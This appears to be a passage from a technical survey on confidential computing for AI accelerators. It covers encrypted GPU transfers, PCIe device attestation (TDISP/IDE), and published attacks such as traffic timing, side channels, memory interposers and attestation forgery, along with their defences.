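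The VM and the GPU both count initialisation values (IVs), so the block's IV must match the GPU's count when the block arrives. Suppose the next IV is 20. PipeLLM encrypts the block with 23 to leave room for small transfers. If two of these happen first, they use 20 and 21. PipeLLM then sends one dummy byte with 22, and the block can follow with 23. If four small transfers happen first, they use 20 to 23, and PipeLLM has to encrypt the block again.

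A wrong guess could also expose data. After discarding a block encrypted with IV 23, PipeLLM may reuse that IV for other data, and a host that had seen both ciphertexts could exploit the repetition. The ciphertext therefore has to stay in private memory until PipeLLM confirms it will be used.

PipeLLM kept the throughput loss below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. The encryption still takes as much work, but most of it happens while the GPU is busy computing. PipeLLM's designers acknowledge that it creates new side channels. It would also work less well for programs whose memory use is hard to predict.

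### A simulation of NPUs

The much larger overheads in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 47.88% to 73.45% before the first token and 40.36% to 44.94% afterwards, come from their simulation of re-encryption between a CPU and an NPU and are not GPU results.

The researchers ran this test in SCALE-Sim, a program that counts an NPU's clock cycles, rather than on a GPU or physical NPU. They set encryption and tags to 40 cycles each.

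The start-up figure includes the time the CPU and NPU take to exchange counters and tags. An H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so it needs neither this exchange nor the re-encryption. The simulation therefore shows a problem that mismatched memory encryption could cause in future chips, but it is a poor guide to performance on today's GPUs.

### How a verified device gets direct access

The standard remedy is to let the VM verify the device and then grant it access to the VM's private memory. In the PCIe standard, this process is called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol). It builds on SPDM, which also sets up the H100's keys, and on IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts the link.

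A trusted component called the security manager carries out most of the process, because the VM cannot rely on the host to do so:

1. **Authenticate the device.** The security manager opens an SPDM session and obtains the device's certificates and the measurements of its firmware.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The manager installs IDE keys in the device and in the CPU's PCIe port. Hardware at each end then encrypts every packet with AES-GCM and checks its tag.
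3. **Lock the configuration.** The host assigns the device to the VM, and the device locks its settings so that the host cannot change them after the VM has checked them.
4. **Check the evidence.** The VM asks the manager to certify the device and examines its identity, its firmware and a report of its interface.
5. **Admit the device.** If the VM accepts, the device starts running for that VM. The IOMMU lets its DMA reach the VM's private memory, and the VM can use the device's registers directly.

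By Sridhara and colleagues' count, the data then needs one copy instead of three and no software encryption. If the link hardware could encrypt at the full 51.6 GB/s, transferring the 80 GB of weights would take 1.6 seconds instead of about 8. The 1.6 seconds is a calculation, because all the GPU measurements above come from systems with staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid note that if the network card is also a verified device, it could again exchange data directly with the GPU.

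Link encryption alone is not enough, because whoever sets the keys can read the traffic. Sridhara and colleagues warn that an untrusted hypervisor could do this if it had access to the IDE keys. Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, gives this as the reason for a separate security manager in Linux. A confidential VM can later ask the manager to certify the device, but it could not trust keys that the host's Linux had installed.

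TDISP does not cover NVLink traffic, which relies on other protections, and it does not encrypt the accelerator's own memory. Wang and colleagues add that it does not remove the re-encryption caused by mismatched chunk sizes.

### Three processor makers and one research system

AMD, Intel and Arm each have their own version of the process. They differ mainly in where the security manager runs.

| | Security manager | Linux support |
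|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on a separate security processor | Link encryption from version 6.19 |
| Intel TDX Connect | Software in a protected mode of the CPU | Planned to follow AMD's |
| Arm CCA | Software in a protected mode of the CPU | Planned to follow AMD's |

Sridhara and colleagues at ETH Zurich built ACAI, which extends Arm's CCA so that its confidential VMs, called realms, can use PCIe accelerators. Arm's hardware already checks whether a device belongs to the same "world" as the memory it tries to access. But all realms are in one world, so that check alone would let one customer's GPU read another customer's data.

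The hypervisor also programs the IOMMU, so it could give the VM and its GPU two different views of the same addresses. They would then work on different data without noticing. ACAI's trusted software therefore enforces five rules:

- Each accelerator has an identity that nobody can forge, which it receives after attestation.
- Only one realm owns and configures it.
- The realm and the accelerator use the same address translations.
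- Within the protected area, each piece of physical memory has only one address in one VM.
- Only one accelerator can reach each piece of that area.

ACAI needs no changes to Arm's hardware or to accelerators that already have a TEE. With ACAI, programs took on average 43.5% longer on a GPU and 12.1% longer on an FPGA than without protection. These figures can't be used to predict the speed of a real product, because no processor with CCA was available and the researchers combined a simulator with measurements from an older Arm board. The GPU was also an old consumer card, a GeForce GTX 460 SE, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

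### What works in late 2026

Linux began to support the process with version 6.19. Williams submitted the code on 5 December 2025, and the merge was confirmed the next day (pr-tracker-bot, 2025). On AMD processors, this version can authenticate a device and encrypt its link, which helps protect against a probe on the link. It does not yet let a device access a confidential VM's memory, and it includes only skeleton support for TDISP.

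Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases for the work:

1. Encrypt the link, on the host only.
2. Lock the device and let the VM accept it.
3. Allow direct register access and DMA.
4. Give the VM the device's certificates and measurements.

AMD's code for the second phase was submitted in February 2026. Williams expected the Intel and Arm code to follow within one or two releases after 6.19, once developers had resolved other dependencies. Staging buffers become unnecessary only in the third phase, and a user has good reason to wait for the fourth before trusting a device with private data.

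AMD's EPYC 9005 series and some of Intel's Xeon 6 processors already have link encryption, but direct access also requires support from the accelerator and its driver. Gu and colleagues found direct access disabled or unavailable on their H100 server. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes described a staging buffer for every GPU with a confidential mode (the Hopper models, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000). Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

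Google Cloud already rents the machine that Wang, Waqas and Smith tested, a confidential VM with one H100 and Intel TDX, with the slowdowns described above. In October 2026, Sommer and colleagues still described TDISP as not yet widely available commercially. A customer who needs a confidential GPU now should therefore plan for a staging buffer and choose serving software that performs well with one.

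### Three flaws in the link encryption

In December 2025, the standards body for PCIe disclosed three flaws in the specification of IDE itself. Four Intel employees had found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). All three allow a receiver to accept genuine data at the wrong time or in the wrong place:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A receiving port does not detect that packets have changed order | A "data ready" signal overtakes the data, and the VM reads an old value |
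| CVE-2025-9613 | After a read request times out, a new request reuses its tag number | The late answer to the first request passes as the answer to the second |
| CVE-2025-9614 | The link does not clear old packets or change keys when a device moves to a new owner | A delayed write from the previous owner's session takes effect in the new one |

The specification gave chip designers too little guidance on these cases, so a chip could follow it and still be vulnerable. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected, without giving a reason. Most of the other companies on its list, including Arm, Google and Microsoft, had not stated their position. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* names the Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 lines, which are among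 the chips a server would need for direct access.

The fix consists of a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard, which manufacturers should apply, and a draft change to the packet-ordering rules, which will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply the draft change to existing PCIe 5 systems. Server owners need firmware updates from their suppliers. They cannot rely on noticing an attack, because the errors happen below the level that an operating system can detect.

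AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw at 1.8 out of 10 for severity, partly because an attack is complex and requires high privileges on the machine. That rating is sensible for most computers, but a confidential VM is meant to withstand an attacker who already has those privileges, so the flaws matter more to its users than the score suggests. They also matter more without staging buffers. When a staging buffer is used, the VM and the GPU count their own IVs and would detect a message that arrived late or out of order, whatever happened on the link, whereas direct access relies on the link's encryption to detect it.

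## What an I/O firewall does not stop

Chip makers can correct the flaws in PCIe's link encryption, but other attacks work even when a firewall blocks every forbidden access and encrypts everything it passes. These attacks exploit assumptions behind the firewall's design, such as that the VM holding the keys is trustworthy or that it is hard to attach a probe to the server's memory.

### What the timing of encrypted traffic reveals

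Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or the time it was sent. The host can see when the driver starts a program on the GPU and when the GPU reports that the program has finished. If a program's running time depends on its data, the host learns something about the data.

*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested a timing attack on ResNet50 running on AMD GPUs. Each layer of the network corresponds roughly to one GPU program. The attacker runs their own images through the network, records how long each layer takes, and trains a second model to guess the type of image from these times. The attacker never needs to see the victim's images.

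With two types of image, the attack guessed the type correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With four types it was right 42% of the time, and with 30 its accuracy was still more than 1.9 times chance. The total running time alone revealed almost nothing. Processing images in batches did not hide their type. When all 32 images in a batch were the same type, out of four possible types, accuracy rose to 65.4%.

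Hunt and colleagues suspect that multiplying by zero takes a different amount of time than other multiplications. When they set all the network's weights to zero, accuracy fell almost to chance, probably because every multiplication then involved a zero, whatever the image showed.

The attack is a proof of concept. For convenience, the researchers timed the programs from inside the GPU's user-level software, but a hostile operating system could observe the same events. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs. The H100 leaves some queue metadata readable, but it is unclear how much this would reveal about a prompt. The host can probably estimate the length of a chatbot's answer because standard serving software copies each new token back through the staging buffer.

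### Sending commands at a fixed rate

Telekine, the defence by Hunt and colleagues, sends commands on a schedule that does not depend on the data. The application and the GPU's software library run on the user's own computer, and the cloud server only relays encrypted messages to the GPU.

For neural networks, Telekine sends 512 program launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. It pads each launch to 320 bytes, splits large transfers into equal pieces, and sends dummy launches and data when the application has nothing to send. The data transfers alone need a constant rate of:

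2 × 1 MB ÷ 0.030 s = 66.7 MB/s, or 533 Mb/s

A GPU program often has to wait for its input, and the wait would normally be visible in the traffic. Telekine moves the waiting into the GPU, where a small program checks a buffer until a tag shows that the data has arrived. The user's computer collects a result by fetching the output buffer at every scheduled time until it finds the right tag, so the host can't tell which fetch contained the result.

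The table shows the cost on a simulated connection with a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

| Workload | Time relative to unprotected system |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, 1 image | 13.7× (273 ms instead of 20) |
| ResNet50, batch of 64 images | 1.67× |
| ResNet50, batch of 256 images | 1.21× |
| Training three image-recognition networks | 1.10–1.22× |
| Graph algorithms on one or two GPUs | 1.18–1.41× |

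Large batches and training suit Telekine because the GPU computes for a long time between exchanges. A single chat request is closer to the first row. Distance can also slow training. One of the three networks took 2.09 times as long to train with a round trip of 50 milliseconds.

With Telekine, different kinds of work use different schedules, so the host can distinguish neural networks from graph algorithms. The host can also see the total running time unless the user chooses to disguise it. Copies between GPUs travel through the user's computer, which would be very slow for a large model split across several GPUs.

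A complete system would also need a GPU that accepts dummy launches and hides when each program finishes. Hunt and colleagues had no such GPU, so they imitated the extra decryption in the relay software, and their figures are estimates.

### Why isolated memory does not hide a lookup

An attacker can also learn from the addresses a program accesses. Suppose a clinic keeps encrypted patient records in a cloud database. If an attacker who controls the host sees the same location being read every time a certain patient visits, they can recognise that patient's record without decrypting it.

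High-bandwidth memory inside the chip package hides both data and addresses if a firewall isolates it. Guo and colleagues say their BOLT database needs more than that, for two reasons. Accelerators have between 16 and 256 GB of this memory, while a single processor can have 6 TB of ordinary memory, so most records must stay in host memory, where the host can watch every access. The driver on the host also normally manages the accelerator's memory and starts its work, so the host can learn about a lookup from what the driver does.

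BOLT groups the records into bins of fixed size. For each lookup, the accelerator reads a whole bin and then moves the data to new, randomly chosen bins, so repeated lookups of one record do not produce a recognisable pattern. A table in the isolated memory lists where each record is. The accelerator manages its own memory and sends encrypted replies of a fixed length, so the host's software only starts the system and relays messages.

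The isolated table greatly reduces the extra traffic. In the common tree-based designs, the traffic for each lookup grows with (log₂ N)², where N is the number of records, but in BOLT it grows only with log₂ log₂ N. For a billion records, these values are about 900 and 5, though they describe growth rather than actual slowdowns. In tests on a Xilinx U55C FPGA, BOLT ran queries up to 480 times as fast as earlier designs that hide access patterns.

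BOLT avoids Telekine's constant traffic to the user's computer, but it does only one job. Moving a GPU's whole driver into the device would be much harder. Many neural networks also need this protection less than a database does, because they read the same weights in the same order for every prompt. But if a model uses different weights for different tokens and keeps some of those weights in host memory, the host could see which weights each token used.

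### Neighbours on the same chip

An I/O firewall fully isolates two programs only if they can affect each other solely through accesses it can check. Programs on one chip can also affect each other through their shared power supply and often through shared caches.

On an FPGA, heavy activity in one part of the chip slightly lowers the voltage elsewhere, which slows other circuits a little. An attacker can use a circuit that measures this delay to infer what a neighbouring circuit is doing, even with no data connection between the two. Renting the whole FPGA removes other customers but not the cloud provider's shell, which could in principle contain such a sensor. Designers can make a circuit's power use depend less on its data, but this requires extra logic.

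Hunt and colleagues report that researchers have extracted encryption keys through shared GPU hardware and identified websites from GPU performance counters. Gu and colleagues list more recent work on NVIDIA GPUs, including leaks through caches and weaknesses in the feature that divides one GPU among several users. Most of these attacks require the attacker and the victim to share the GPU.

NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks many side-channel attacks by giving each GPU to one VM and turning off the performance counters. The problem returns if a customer runs programs for several users in that VM, and it also affects designs that share an accelerator to save money. Honeycomb, for example, checks which addresses a program can reach, but a program that uses only permitted addresses can still time its own accesses to a shared cache. The simplest defence is to run one user's program at a time and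 clear the caches and memory in between.

### Probes on the processor's memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory of server processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Processors | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel and AMD | Alters signals to reach protected memory |
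| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel | Records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel and AMD | Records encrypted data |

The equipment is cheap. The interposer for Battering RAM cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as the server's operator already does.

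WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. Server processors use AES-XTS without a new initialisation value for each write, so the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. An attacker who watches for long enough can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known data. Traffic to an H100, by contrast, uses a new initialisation value for every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts.

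Intel (2026) acknowledges this limit in a technical paper, rating its protection of secrets against physical attacks as partial because it works only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once. An optional mode adds an integrity code that detects some tampering, but neither mode detects replay by a physical attacker. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger protection for up to 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this stronger protection so that servers could encrypt as much as 1 TB.

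AMD's latest processors hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it still crosses the wires to the memory module. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from a confidential VM on one of these processors.

### A genuine GPU report from the wrong machine

In the most serious result for AI users, Chuang and colleagues took an Intel server whose status was fully up to date and extracted the key used to authenticate its attestation reports. With this key, they could sign a valid report for a VM that had no protection.

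A user of a confidential NVIDIA GPU has to check two reports, one for the GPU and one for the VM. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged VM report with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A code notebook service and a language model front end both passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while their work ran outside any TEE. Both relied on dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's confidential VMs.

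The attack worked because the user has only the processor's attestation as evidence of what the VM is and where the data will go. It did not break the GPU's firewall or steal the GPU's identity key.

The weights, prompts and session keys first pass through the VM's memory, which is on ordinary modules that can take an interposer. Keeping the H100's memory inside the chip package, where a memory-module interposer cannot fit, therefore does not protect a system that depends on the processor's memory.

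ShEF, ITX and Ascend-CC keep their keys on the accelerator or its board and do not trust the host's processor, so stealing Intel's attestation key would not help an attacker impersonate them. They have other physical weaknesses, such as the exposed wiring on ITX's prototype board.

No software update fixes the encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with new microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor. Programs can mix random values into their secrets before storing them, but Intel warns that doing this only once makes the attacker's dictionary larger without stopping the attack. The values have to change with every write, which takes extra memory.

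Some operators of blockchain services have started to accept only servers in known data centres or, more strictly, individual processors on an approved list. These checks can keep secrets away from a machine in an attacker's home, but users have to trust whoever guards the approved machines.

### Attackers already inside the firewall

A firewall gives anyone who controls the customer's VM the same access as the customer, so an attacker who breaks into the VM doesn't need a flaw in the firewall. A bug in the model-serving software may be enough to break in. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker could then launch attacks that require direct GPU access, such as injecting code into GPU programs.

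The processor's protection can fail too. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP using only software, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Users can reject VMs with outdated processor firmware, but this helps only after the maker has found and fixed the flaw.

Accelerator firmware is a more direct risk because it runs on the device that holds the plaintext and sets up the firewall. Secure boot and attestation stop an attacker from loading altered firmware, but they do not help if the maker signs flawed firmware or if the signature check is faulty.

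Signature checks on firmware can be faulty. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures, which let an attacker load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. The same mistake in an accelerator would give an attacker control from inside the firewall. Designs that let a hostile driver supply the GPU's firmware, such as StrongBox and CAGE, are especially exposed.

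Staging buffers limit the damage that malicious firmware can do to the VM. Nertney points out that even a malicious H100 can reach only the VM's shared pages. Direct access through TDISP removes this limit for any device that the VM accepts, so verifying that device's firmware becomes more important.

### The host can always switch the device off

A firewall cannot force the host to supply power, deliver messages or keep a VM running, so designers usually leave denial of service out of their threat models.

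Switching off an H100 should not expose its secrets, because the GPU loses its session keys when it resets. The customer still loses time and any unsaved work. A training job can resume elsewhere from encrypted checkpoints, but the customer needs a copy the host cannot delete and a way to tell which checkpoint is newest. A service that must stay online needs a second provider.

### Whom the vendors' limits suit

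Intel and AMD consider the 2025 attacks out of scope because they use a physical interposer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement leaves this policy unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. After WireTap, The Hacker News (2025) reported the advice to run servers in secure places and choose cloud providers with independent physical security.

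NVIDIA's stated goals are broader. In 2023, Nertney listed "basic physical attacks" as in scope and only sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service as out of scope. One goal was that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data or code. But the DDR memory belongs to the processor, and Intel and AMD treat interposers on it as out of scope. NVIDIA therefore cannot meet this goal for the whole system unless the processor makers improve their memory encryption.

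Whether these limits are reasonable depends on who runs the building:

| Attack | Customer of a well-guarded cloud | Data centre run by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of encrypted traffic | Open to a rogue administrator | Open to the operator |
| Leakage between programs on one chip | Avoidable by renting the whole device | Avoidable only if the device enforces it |
| Memory interposer | Requires access to the server | The operator can install one at leisure |
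| Break-in to the VM | Possible through a software flaw | Possible, with more time and control |
| Switching the device off | The provider would lose business | The operator may have no reason not to |

The vendors' limits are acceptable for most cloud customers, because the provider has a reputation to protect and an administrator working remotely cannot install an interposer. The main remaining risk is someone with a legitimate reason to handle the servers. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance, and warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

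Some customers trust their provider much more than the technology requires. In October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* examined a timing attack on Intel TDX that needs full control of the host and a modified hypervisor. Flashbots concluded that the attack did not directly affect its products, because it trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may be a sensible business decision, but TDX is designed to protect customers even when the hypervisor has been tampered with.

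The limits do not suit a data centre run by an adversary. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, and often let anyone join whose machine passes attestation. The operator can buy the equipment and take as long as necessary to attach it. Vendors design TEEs to withstand a hostile operating system but exclude the physical part of such an attack. If a developer sells a server with a valuable model inside, the buyer is in the same position as the operator.

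A developer whose model runs on a server in the buyer's building cannot rely on location checks. A safer design would keep the keys and plaintext weights inside the accelerator's package and encrypt the links between accelerators, so that probing the processor's memory would reveal nothing useful. The buyer could still measure the timing of the traffic, look for flaws in the firmware and turn the server off.
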